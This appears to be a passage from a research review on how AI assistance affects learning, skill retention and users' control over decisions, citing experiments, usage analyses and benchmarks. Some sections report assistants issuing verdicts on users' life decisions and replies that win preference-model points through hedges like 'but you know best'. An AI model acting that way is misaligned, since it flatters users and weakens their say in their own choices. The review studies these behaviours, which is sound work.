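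The evidence is still limited. The students who used the unrestricted chatbot were volunteers, and both groups had previously used tutors that made them work for help. Brender and colleagues did not include a group that had received direct answers from the start.

Guidance doesn't always feel like a burden, either. In the fence experiment, people with the Socratic tutor rated the effort and other burdens of practicing 0.38 SD lower than people who got explanations, although Asher and colleagues had expected the longer Socratic sessions to seem more burdensome. The difference was larger for people who knew less at the start. The ratings may have been lower because this tutor stepped in after a specific mistake and left nobody stuck for long.

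### Homework after ChatGPT

Outside experiments, students can open a chatbot in another tab, and their homework websites have no record of it. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for indirect signs of this in 3.2 million problem attempts made between 2015 and 2025 on ALEKS, an online math platform. They did not observe AI use directly.

The method compares how long students spend on two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into ChatGPT and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem, which requires moving points or lines on the screen, is much harder to give to a chatbot. If students were just getting faster at math, or the platform were getting easier to use, the time spent on both kinds should fall, whereas chatbot use should reduce it mainly on word problems.

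After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. The drop was 31.3 percent for high school students and 9 percent for middle school students, with no detectable change for fifth graders. Time spent on graph problems was stable.

The 26.9 percent fall in time spent on problems among college students could have occurred even if most of them weren't copying. Rismanchian and colleagues averaged the logarithm of time, so if pasting a problem into a chatbot cuts the time spent on it by four-fifths, pasting in about one attempt in five would produce that fall. The average would be the same whether a few students pasted every problem or many students pasted a few.

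A second check compares supervised and unsupervised use of the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to math courses. When students took the test unsupervised, their time on word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems, but there was no such fall when they were supervised.

Scores followed a similar pattern. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. A student who would once have got 60 percent of such problems right would now get about 53 percent. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent. A change in the curriculum or the student body probably would not make students worse at word problems only on supervised tests.

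There is therefore strong evidence that students used AI, but weaker evidence that it caused them to learn less. The homework data and the test data come from different students, so Rismanchian and colleagues can't show that the students who rushed their homework were the ones who later did badly. The supervised scores come from 6,698 answers, and the fall in those scores could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the company would not obviously benefit from a finding that students are bypassing its product.

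The records also don't show why students did it. A student who already understood the method and saw no point in a tenth example would look the same in the records as one who meant to study but gave in. The research method may not work for much longer, because newer models can read graphs and operate a web browser.

### A lapse of self-control or a reasonable choice

People who take a direct answer may be acting against their own goals. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, applies to AI the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a person is less like one decision-maker than several, present and future, who don't always want the same thing. For example, a student may plan on Monday to work through a problem set, but by Sunday night just want the answers.

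Economists often model this by assuming that people give extra weight to the present. Suppose working through the garden problem takes effort worth 6 points to a student and brings a benefit worth 10 points in the exam, and the student counts later benefits at half their value. A second student faces the same effort but will hardly use algebra again, so the benefit is only 4.

| | Deciding a week ahead | Deciding with the problem in front of them |
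|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 10 | 5 against 3: do the work | 5 against 6: take the answer |
| Benefit of 4 | 2 against 3: take the answer | 2 against 6: take the answer |

On Sunday night both students ask for the answer, and their requests would look the same in the logs. But only the first has a self-control problem, because that student has gone back on an earlier plan. A study mode that kept students working would serve the first student's own goal but waste the second student's time.

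The chess players are the best evidence of a self-control problem. They had joined a club and signed up for extra training, so they presumably wanted to improve. In surveys and interviews, they said that relying on the button would hurt their progress, and one said it "won't win me games against humans later on", but they went on to use it more. Asked what kind of help they would want in future training, 40 percent of the players with the button chose no tips at all, making it the most popular answer.

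Glessmer plausibly reads this as a wish to avoid temptation. But the question was hypothetical, and turning down all tips also means turning down the alerts that revealed nothing about the answer. Some of the 40 percent may just have found tips distracting.

Other features of the experiment could have encouraged players to press the button. The app had a leaderboard that ranked them partly on performance, so revealed moves may have raised their rank. The engine also adapted to each player. If it counted moves made with help, players would have faced opponents too strong for them and needed more help each week, even if their willpower had stayed the same.

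Much of the behavior in the programming course looks reasonable by comparison. Most students who used the button used it selectively, often to get past an obstacle or check their work, and the tasks barely affected their grades. The students who called themselves lazy are the exception, and we can't tell from their remarks how many others felt the same.

Outside education, a direct answer is often all a person needs. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 70 percent of 250,000 conversations with Claude as involving learning, but its definition covered anyone trying to acquire a piece of information, so the figure doesn't measure demand for tutoring. Someone who asks how compound interest works because a bank statement looks odd would count as learning, and would probably go elsewhere if the assistant replied, "What do you think happens to the interest in year two?"

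Some people may also take the answer because they mistakenly think it helps them learn. In the Turkish trial, students with the open chatbot did not realize that they had learned less. A warning might help these students, though it would be useless to the chess players, who said they already knew the downside.

### What would tell them apart

Researchers could learn the most by letting people set limits in advance. In the programming course, students could have decided on Monday whether the "See Solution" button would work for them the following Sunday. Only students who expect to be tempted have a reason to disable the button, since it does no harm if left alone. If many disabled it on Monday and asked for it back on Sunday, that would be good evidence of a self-control problem, particularly if they had paid a small price for the limit.

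The researchers could then grant a random half of these requests and compare the two groups on a later exam to see whether the limit helped the people who had wanted it. After the exam, they could ask both groups which version they would choose next time. The answers would help distinguish a change of mind from a lapse, because a student who discovered on Sunday that the task was badly written might have had good reason to want the button back.

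Low demand for limits would be harder to interpret, because some people don't anticipate their own lapses and would turn down a limit they later needed. Researchers could identify them by asking participants to predict their own behavior. A chess player who expects to request two moves a game in the last week of the study, but requests 11, has underestimated how often they would ask for help, even if they never wanted the move button removed.

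Hamsa Bastani has suggested making students wait 30 seconds for a hint to protect their effort. A short delay could also test whether people request answers deliberately or on impulse. Someone who has decided that a problem isn't worth 20 minutes should still be willing to wait half a minute for the solution, whereas an impulse may pass. If a short wait eliminated most requests, few of them could have been deliberate.

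Changing the stakes would test the reasonable-choice explanation directly. An instructor could announce that two of the three programming tasks would be on the exam. If students are saving effort for what matters, they should use the button less on those two tasks and keep using it on the third.

To find out which students misjudge how much they learn from answers, researchers could show students their scores without AI after practicing with hints and after practicing with answers, then let them choose again. Those who switch to hints had probably made this mistake. Those who keep asking for answers may lack willpower or may not care much about the skill, and asking them to choose a week ahead would help researchers tell which.

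## Explaining the work instead of only doing it

People who ask an AI for help at work usually need the finished product, so an AI that withholds it to teach them is of little use. An assistant can still try to help them keep their skills by explaining its work or leaving them a part worth doing. The best evidence on whether this works comes from programming, where researchers can test how well people understand code they have just produced.

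### Three ways to help with one function

Suppose a shopkeeper who is learning to program wants a function that averages the sales in a file, and some of the amounts are blank. If the file contains 10, 20 and a blank, skipping the blank gives an average of 15, while counting it as zero gives 10. The function could also stop and report an error.

An assistant that does the work and states its reasons would write the whole function, make it skip blanks, and explain that a blank probably means somebody forgot to enter the amount. The shopkeeper can use the code immediately. If blanks in this shop actually mean that an item was given away, a shopkeeper who reads the explanation can catch the mistake.

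An assistant that leaves a chosen part to the user would write the code that opens the file and calculates the average, then ask the shopkeeper to write the two or three lines that handle blanks. Those lines contain the only real decision in the function.

An assistant that explains without doing the work would describe how to go through a file line by line and how each way of handling blanks changes the average. The shopkeeper would write everything. This is the slowest of the three approaches and the closest to a chatbot's study mode.

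Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers the first two as "output styles", sets of instructions that apply to every reply in a session. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, in the Explanatory style Claude Code does the task as usual and adds short blocks labeled "Insight", each with two or three points about the code or the choices behind it. The blocks appear in the conversation, not in the files, so a colleague who opens the code later won't see them.

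The Learning style adds the same blocks and also asks the user to write some of the code. Claude writes the routine parts. When it reaches a real design decision, such as how to handle errors, it leaves a few lines blank and marks the place with a "TODO(human)" comment. It tells the user what it has built so far, what to write and what to consider, then waits. Once the user has written the lines, Claude comments on them and continues.

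This pause demands much more of users than the Explanatory style does, because they can skim past an Insight block but have to respond to the pause. It also demands more than an approval prompt, which needs only a yes or no. Still, nothing enforces the wait. Anthropic describes a style as an instruction that Claude is not guaranteed to follow, and users can switch styles mid-session.

Few programmers are likely to end up in either teaching style by accident. Claude Code starts in its Default style, and users have to type a command, open a menu or edit a settings file to change it. The command and the menus change the style only for the current project. Anyone who types "explanatory" in a settings file without the capital E gets the Default style instead. Both styles are also designed to give longer replies, which use more tokens, the units of text AI companies usually measure and charge for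 use by.

In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation listed only two built-in alternatives to the Default style, Explanatory and Learning. The company has since added a Proactive style, in which Claude makes routine decisions without stopping to ask, and a Concise style, which shortens its replies. Both save the user time and may reflect what programmers were asking for. The documentation gives no usage figures, however, so outsiders can't compare demand for the teaching styles with demand for the faster ones.

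### A randomized test with an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on whether AI help affects what programmers learn on the job. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in an Anthropic fellowship program. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. In its summary, Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

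Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone could use written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. The researchers had told them to expect a quiz but also to work as fast as they could.

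Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, while the group without it averaged 67 percent. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the effect is large, at 0.74 SD (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). However, everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

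The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI hit a median of three errors while coding, compared with one for people with AI, and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned to debug by having to fix more errors. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

These comparisons between the two groups are randomized, but those in the next table are observational because everyone in it had the assistant and chose how to use it. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 people into six patterns of use.

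| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
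| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. People who ask more questions may be more curious or more capable and might have scored well anyway, so this gap doesn't show that asking for explanations removes the harm. Anthropic also warns that the patterns do not establish a causal link, and the 86 percent comes from two people.

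The second row most resembles the Explanatory style, except that those three people asked for their explanations, whereas the style provides them without being asked. Nobody used the assistant in a way that resembled the Learning style. However, participants who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it in, so if the Learning style's practice of having people fill in a few lines helps them learn, the benefit probably comes from having to decide what to write.

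Of the 25 participants who had AI and whose recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and requests for explanations outnumbered requests for code by 79 to 51. But they were expecting a quiz and each received $150 however much they produced, so they had more reason to ask than an employee with a deadline.

The pilot studies are less encouraging about what people do unsupervised. In the first, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, typically by copying the instructions into a chatbot and pasting back the result. In the second, about a quarter did so despite more explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and record participants' screens to get a group that worked without AI.

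### Later experiments

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents need even less from the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students. A randomly chosen half had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that answered questions about syntax and showed generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a variation of tic-tac-toe as a web page and did not know that a test would follow.

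Students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but then scored more than 0.8 SD lower on questions about their own code. In a final task, everyone had to add features to their game with only the chatbot for help. Students from the agent group started with better code but understood it less well, and they did not score much higher than the others.

This is the closest to a randomized comparison between doing the work and explaining without doing it. It also gives reason to doubt the Explanatory style, because the agent summarized its changes and let students review them before accepting, yet this did not make up for students not having written the work themselves. Insight blocks might do better because they give reasons as well as descriptions, but none of these experiments tested Claude Code's styles.

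Only six of the 27 agent users asked for an explanation, and these requests made up less than 5 percent of prompts. By contrast, 25 users copied the task's requirements into the prompt. The six who asked for explanations averaged 63.5 percent on the comprehension questions, slightly below the 65.4 percent for those who copied requirements. Students who specified in technical terms how the code should work did best, at 74.3 percent. The groups are small and overlap, and students chose their own prompts, so these figures can't show that explanations are useless. But they don't confirm the more hopeful pattern among Shen and Tamkin's participants.

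How students reviewed the agent's work was also related to their understanding. Seven students accepted changes one file at a time and averaged 77.7 percent, while six accepted changes by sending the next prompt and averaged 61.5 percent. The first group also tended to know more about web programming beforehand, but their average was still lower than that of the students who had used the chatbot.

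Students recognized that they understood their code less well with the agent, but preferred it anyway because it was quick and easy. Even those who had used the chatbot preferred an agent for future tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5 compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. They rated the option to switch between the two at 4.1. Switching would let people write the parts they want to understand, but it would also make it easy to hand everything over to the agent.

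The loss of understanding lasts at least a couple of days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) randomly assigned 55 students, balanced by gender, to work on three short C programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the programs (89 percent versus 69 percent) but lower on questions about the work, both immediately afterward (41 percent versus 53 percent) and 48 hours later (39 percent versus 52 percent).

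Some of those questions were about details of the submitted solutions, so the gap partly reflects familiarity with particular programs rather than programming skill. Familiarity matters if the student has to repair the program later. It may also affect how responsible people feel for their work. Students with ChatGPT considered 45 percent of the submitted answers their own, compared with 81 percent in the other group.

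In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 participants, including students, academics and professional developers, to write one short piece of Java code alone and produce another with a chatbot. They assigned the tasks partly at random, then planted errors in both pieces of code. Participants finished searching the code they had written alone 20 percent faster on average and found 11 percent more of the errors.

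That gap may understate the effect of current tools. For privacy reasons, the researchers ran a fairly small model on their own equipment. In their checks it never solved a task on the first attempt, so its users had to get involved with the code. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less, but this comparison is observational, like the six patterns above.

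Most of the larger experiments found that people understand code less well when an AI writes it, though Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person experiment that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. None of these larger experiments randomly varied whether the AI explained the code it wrote, so the evidence for explanations still comes from people who chose to ask for them. The fence experiment did assign explanations at random, and it found no reliable benefit.

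### How often people ask for explanations

The broadest non-experimental evidence comes from *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford analysis of 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, which uses an AI model to label each conversation and shows outside researchers only totals for groups of conversations.

Claude actively taught in 117,544 conversations, or 47 percent of the study's full sample. The study's headline figure is 67 percent, which is the share of the 175,000 conversations (70 percent of the sample) that the model had already classified as involving learning. Only about 15 percent of the teaching was academic help, and much of the rest concerned health, everyday life and software.

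However, the figure describes what Claude did, and Claude often explains things nobody asked it to explain. Its teaching mixed several methods in 61 percent of cases, demonstrated a procedure step by step in 17 percent and consisted mainly of explanation in 13 percent. Examples, analogies and Socratic questioning together made up only about 9 percent, so guiding questions were rarely the main method.

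How users respond to Claude's output is a better guide to what they want. The model labeled each conversation by the user's main response: using the output directly, seeking to understand it, adapting it, criticizing it or rejecting it. It also rated the stakes of the task on four levels: "ephemeral" (such as private notes), "operational" (such as internal documents), "consequential" (such as a delicate email to a client) and "high-stakes" (such as a contract with legal liability). Among conversations with a task whose stakes could be assessed, 56 percent were consequential or high-stakes.

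Direct use fell from 21 percent of ephemeral tasks to 13 percent of high-stakes ones. Users mainly sought to understand in 11 percent of consequential tasks and 21 percent of high-stakes ones. Conversations also grew longer, from an average of 6.5 turns to 12.4. People apparently ask more questions when a mistake would be serious, even though they seldom choose a setting that makes the assistant teach them.

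The rise in questions can also have a less favorable explanation. Adapting the output was the most common response at every level, but it dropped from 60 percent of consequential tasks to 52 percent of high-stakes ones. The Stanford researchers first interpret this as users examining high-stakes output most closely before relying on it. Later they warn that it might mean weaker oversight, because people are asking about the output instead of changing it. Someone who asks Claude what a contract clause means may be starting a careful check, or may not know enough to do anything except accept the reply.

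Each conversation got only one label, so someone who asked for an explanation and then rewrote the text probably counted as adapting it. The shares for understanding are therefore probably lower than the actual shares of people who asked for an explanation.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), one of a regular series on how people use Claude, classifies conversations by their main product. Explanations were the most common product, at 17 percent of conversations in the chatbot and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. They made up 25 percent of personal conversations and 20 percent of coursework, but only 9 percent of work conversations, where employees more often wanted documents. A document with a good explanation would presumably still count as a document, so this too is a low estimate.

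### Differences between countries

The Stanford researchers compared the 19 countries with at least 2,000 conversations, using an index that rates governments' readiness for AI. Claude taught at similar rates everywhere, but users in higher-rated countries more often sought to understand its output (r = 0.54) and less often used it directly (r = −0.46). The readiness score statistically accounts for about 29 percent of the variation between countries in how often users sought to understand the output. The correlation with direct use is only just statistically significant.

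The comparison covers 19 countries, so a few unusual ones could change either result, and the index rates governments rather than Claude's users. People in different countries also bring different tasks, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, since Anthropic has found that users in lower-income countries delegate more even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. If explanations do protect skill, the benefit may go mainly to countries that already have other advantages, but the comparison didn't measure what anyone learned.

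### What counts as human-led

The study's other prominent result is that 72 percent of conversations were human-led, based on the Human Agency Scale. Stanford researchers developed the scale in 2025 to describe how much a person is involved in a task done with AI. The definitions below paraphrase the labeling model's instructions.

| Level | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI alone | The AI handles the whole task |
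| H2 | Minimal human input | The AI needs a little input to do its best |
| H3 | Equal partnership | Person and AI do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | Human leads, AI assists | The AI requires human input to complete the task |
| H5 | Complete human involvement | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

The 72 percent refers to H4, while H1 and H2 together account for 18 percent. These definitions mostly concern how much input the AI needs, not who makes the decisions. Only 4.9 percent of conversations about personal medical guidance fell into H1 or H2, compared with 58.7 percent of those that produced presentation slides. A person asking about a rash has to describe it, so the AI needs input, but the person may then do exactly what Claude suggests. That person would still rank higher in agency on this scale than someone who settled every argument in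 a presentation before having Claude make the slides.

The result shows that people usually supply information and direction rather than just handing over a task in one message. It is weaker evidence that they remain in charge. The level also varied widely within most kinds of task, which suggests that it depends partly on the user's habits, not only on the task.

The labels may also be unreliable. For each measure, the researchers labeled ten conversations from a public collection and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, the labeling model. The model initially agreed with them 56 percent of the time. They then revised its instructions until it matched their labels on all ten. Because the instructions were tuned on those ten conversations, the model may do considerably worse on new ones. The researchers could not check its labels on the Claude.ai data because they had no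 access to the conversations.

A conversation also doesn't show what happens afterward. The researchers acknowledge that a user who copies a draft without comment may rewrite it in a word processor. Another user may go through five rounds of changes and then send the result without reading it. Someone who asks for an explanation may only skim it.

### Delegating and collaborating

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), like the others in its series, sorts conversations into five types of interaction, grouped into automation and augmentation. Automation covers giving Claude a task outright, such as translating a document, and a "feedback loop", such as having it edit an email and then asking for a more casual tone. Augmentation covers more collaborative work in which the AI complements the user's abilities. A feedback loop could easily count as human-led on the Human Agency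 Scale, since the user keeps giving directions, so a high share of human-led conversations could still include a lot of automation.

In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified about half of Claude.ai use as automation. The share was 77 percent for businesses that built Claude into their own software, where often nobody is present to collaborate. Anthropic reported that by February 2026, augmentation had increased slightly in both settings since its previous report. So people using the chatbot were not steadily handing over more of each task, at least over those few months.

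A year before the June 2026 report, most use of Claude was conversational, but sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that an agent carries out. The Stanford data exclude Claude Code and Cowork. For the June report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and found higher autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points.

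About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest came from differences in the tasks they brought. For example, requests for blog posts and articles were similar, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single user prompt.

Claude Code users more often have Anthropic's most capable models, which might encourage delegation. But among sessions that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic suggests that the product matters more than the model, but people who wanted to delegate a whole article may have picked Claude Code for that reason. If the product does cause the difference, the growth of agents could increase delegation overall even while chatbot users become slightly more collaborative.

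Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their recent sessions and found that 68 percent said they were learning more with AI. The share was about the same however much they delegated to the AI. The survey leaves out infrequent users, and computer and management jobs are heavily overrepresented. Anthropic accepts that people's skills can erode while they report learning more.

These answers can be consistent with the lower quiz scores. A programmer who uses an agent to complete ten projects in the time that two used to take may learn something new from each and feel that they are learning faster, yet understand each project less well than if they had written it themselves. The survey asked about learning new things, while the experiments tested how well participants understood their work.

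## Keeping decisions with the user

An assistant can explain its work thoroughly and still make the user's decisions. Suppose a tenant who is deciding whether to renew a lease asks for help from an assistant with access to their email. The assistant could ask what matters most to them, set out the options without choosing, ask which way they are leaning before it gives a view, or draft an email to the landlord and wait for approval before sending it. Each of these behaviors formally leaves the decision with the tenant, but how much the tenant really decides depends on how they respond to the questions, the options or the request for approval.

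### Asking a clarifying question

The assistant might ask, "Would you rather have a shorter commute or a lower rent?" The tenant's answer helps it recommend a suitable place. But a good question can also make the tenant think the assistant has understood everything else, so they may check its recommendation less carefully.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) found this problem in an experiment with 180 people. Participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and its answers always respected their replies. The others got an answer straight away. Everyone received one sound answer and two that each broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, and one of the assistant's questions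 was whether the participant wanted to install it themselves. A faulty answer might propose a professional installer, as the participant wished, but on a date that was too late.

People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error if a question had covered that part of the decision.

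Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, since the answers these people received took account of their preferences. But anyone could have caught the faulty answers by rereading the task. Participants had no real lock to install, and they might check more carefully if their own money were at stake. Still, 143 of the 180 said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI in daily life.

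People seem happy to adopt clarifying questions, then, but their satisfaction is a poor sign that they are still in control.

### Setting out options without choosing

The assistant might give the tenant the options of renewing for a year, asking for a monthly contract or moving out, with the drawbacks of each. This fails to keep the decision with the tenant if the assistant slants the list toward one option or ends with a recommendation that makes the rest irrelevant. It also fails if the assistant makes the choice when the tenant replies, "Just tell me what to do."

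*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) distinguishes between asking an AI to make a decision or moral judgment, such as "Should I renew?", and asking it for a strategy or other perspectives, such as "How should I go about deciding?" Only the first treats the AI as an oracle. In an experiment with 520 people, those with warmer and more positive views of AI tended to use it as an oracle more. A neutral list of options may therefore suit people who already meant to decide for themselves but disappoint some of those who trust the assistant most.

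Coding agents offer users choices fairly often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped to consult the user, the most common reason, at 35 percent, was to present a choice between approaches. Another 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. The figures don't show whether users compared the approaches or just took the first one.

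### How HumanAgencyBench tests assistants

Asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user are two of the six behaviors that HumanAgencyBench tests. For each behavior, Sturgeon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 3,000 simulated user requests and score their quality. They kept the best 2,000, then chose 500 of those to cover a wide range of topics. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the assistants' replies.

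In the clarifying test, the simulated user asks for a recommendation but leaves out something essential. In the deferral test, the user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. Early versions were too easy, because the models consistently left the decision to the user. Sturgeon and colleagues made the test harder by having the user give reasons the assistant should decide, such as being under stress. The typical reply then expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

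The grades moderately matched the average rating from 468 people (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual raters agreed less with the average of the other raters (0.32), so people differ considerably over what counts as supporting someone's agency.

The main results cover 25 models released up to August 2025. Newer models were much more likely to ask clarifying questions. GPT-4o scored 0.4 percent and GPT-5 scored 77.9 percent. Deferral scores showed no such trend. An Anthropic model from June 2024 scored 74.2 percent, and the company's August 2025 model scored 57.8. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent on deferral, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were worst at avoiding value manipulation. In that test, a user has a harmless but odd priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, and the assistant loses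 points for steering them toward a more conventional choice.

Sturgeon and colleagues have since tested nine models from 2026 on 600 of the requests, under different background instructions. One instruction was to support the user's autonomy and not take control of important decisions. Another was to follow requests directly and avoid unnecessary caveats, delays and follow-up questions.

| Model | Average score with no instruction | Deferral: points gained under the autonomy instruction compared with the direct one |
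|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 48.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.6% | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.6% | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.9% | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30.9% | 46.8 |

The two Claude models led under every instruction. Across all nine models, deferral depended on the instruction more than any other behavior did, with an average gap of 30 points. Part of the gap arises because the autonomy instruction names the behavior and the models do as they are told. But the gap also means that deferral is easy to lose. A user who tells their assistant to be direct and skip the caveats may unintentionally get firmer verdicts on major decisions too.

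### Approval in the moment and regret later

Real users often want those verdicts, according to Sharma and colleagues, who studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mainly had an AI model rate the *potential* for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. The potential for distorted actions is rated moderate if a user regularly asks "what should I do" about significant decisions, and severe if they hand over many decisions in different areas of life.

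Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development, which accounts for about 40 percent of use. The overall rates are therefore low partly because so much of Claude's use is for writing code.

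In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' value judgments, nearly all users asked the assistant for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few pushed back on the answer. Moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people giving ratings had changed.

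Ratings mostly reflect how users feel at the time, which helps explain why approval was high where there was only potential for disempowerment and low where users had acted against their own values. Someone who has just received a confident verdict on a partner's behavior may feel relieved. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives came back and wrote things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me".

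Sharma and colleagues found signs of such misaligned actions in 0.018 percent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent, or about 720, and most of those users expressed no regret. The true numbers are probably higher, because a person who regrets a breakup message may never return to the conversation to say so. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, so regret doesn't prove that the assistant's involvement was the mistake. Researchers would have to ask the same people again after a few weeks to find out how many satisfied users later change their minds.

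The difference between approval and regret also matters for training, because developers use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Picking the highest-scoring replies barely changed how common such answers were. The researchers also noticed that the AI grading these replies sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best", so such a phrase can improve an assistant's score without giving the user any more say.

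### Asking for the user's judgment first

The assistant could instead ask the tenant, "Which way are you leaning, and why?" before giving its own view. A tenant who has committed to an answer can compare the advice with it. This fails if the tenant types "not sure" just to get to the advice.

Researchers call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function, an interruption at the moment of decision that is meant to make people think. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups it with "evaluative AI", which Miller proposed in 2023, because both encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. Clinicians used forcing functions such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs long before *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

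The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing functions: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it, which they could then update. The three worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

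| Result | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient across all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing functions cut overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people who had them still did worse than people with no AI. Across all questions, they did no better than people who saw the AI's suggestion at once, so they must have done slightly worse than that group when the AI was right, by about 5 points on these averages. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that forcing functions improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With a more reliable assistant, they would mainly make sense for decisions where a rare mistake would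 be very serious.

This button resembles the one in the chess experiment, where players learned less if they could ask for the best move. The results are compatible because this button led to more thought than advice that appeared automatically, while the chess experiment compared players who had a button with players who had to choose every move themselves.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. On a five-point scale, participants' wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with forcing functions and 3.78 without. This difference and the difference in trust could both be due to chance. Participants did find forcing functions significantly more complex. People who trusted and liked the system more also did worse when it was wrong, but that could be because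 trusting people follow advice more readily under any design.

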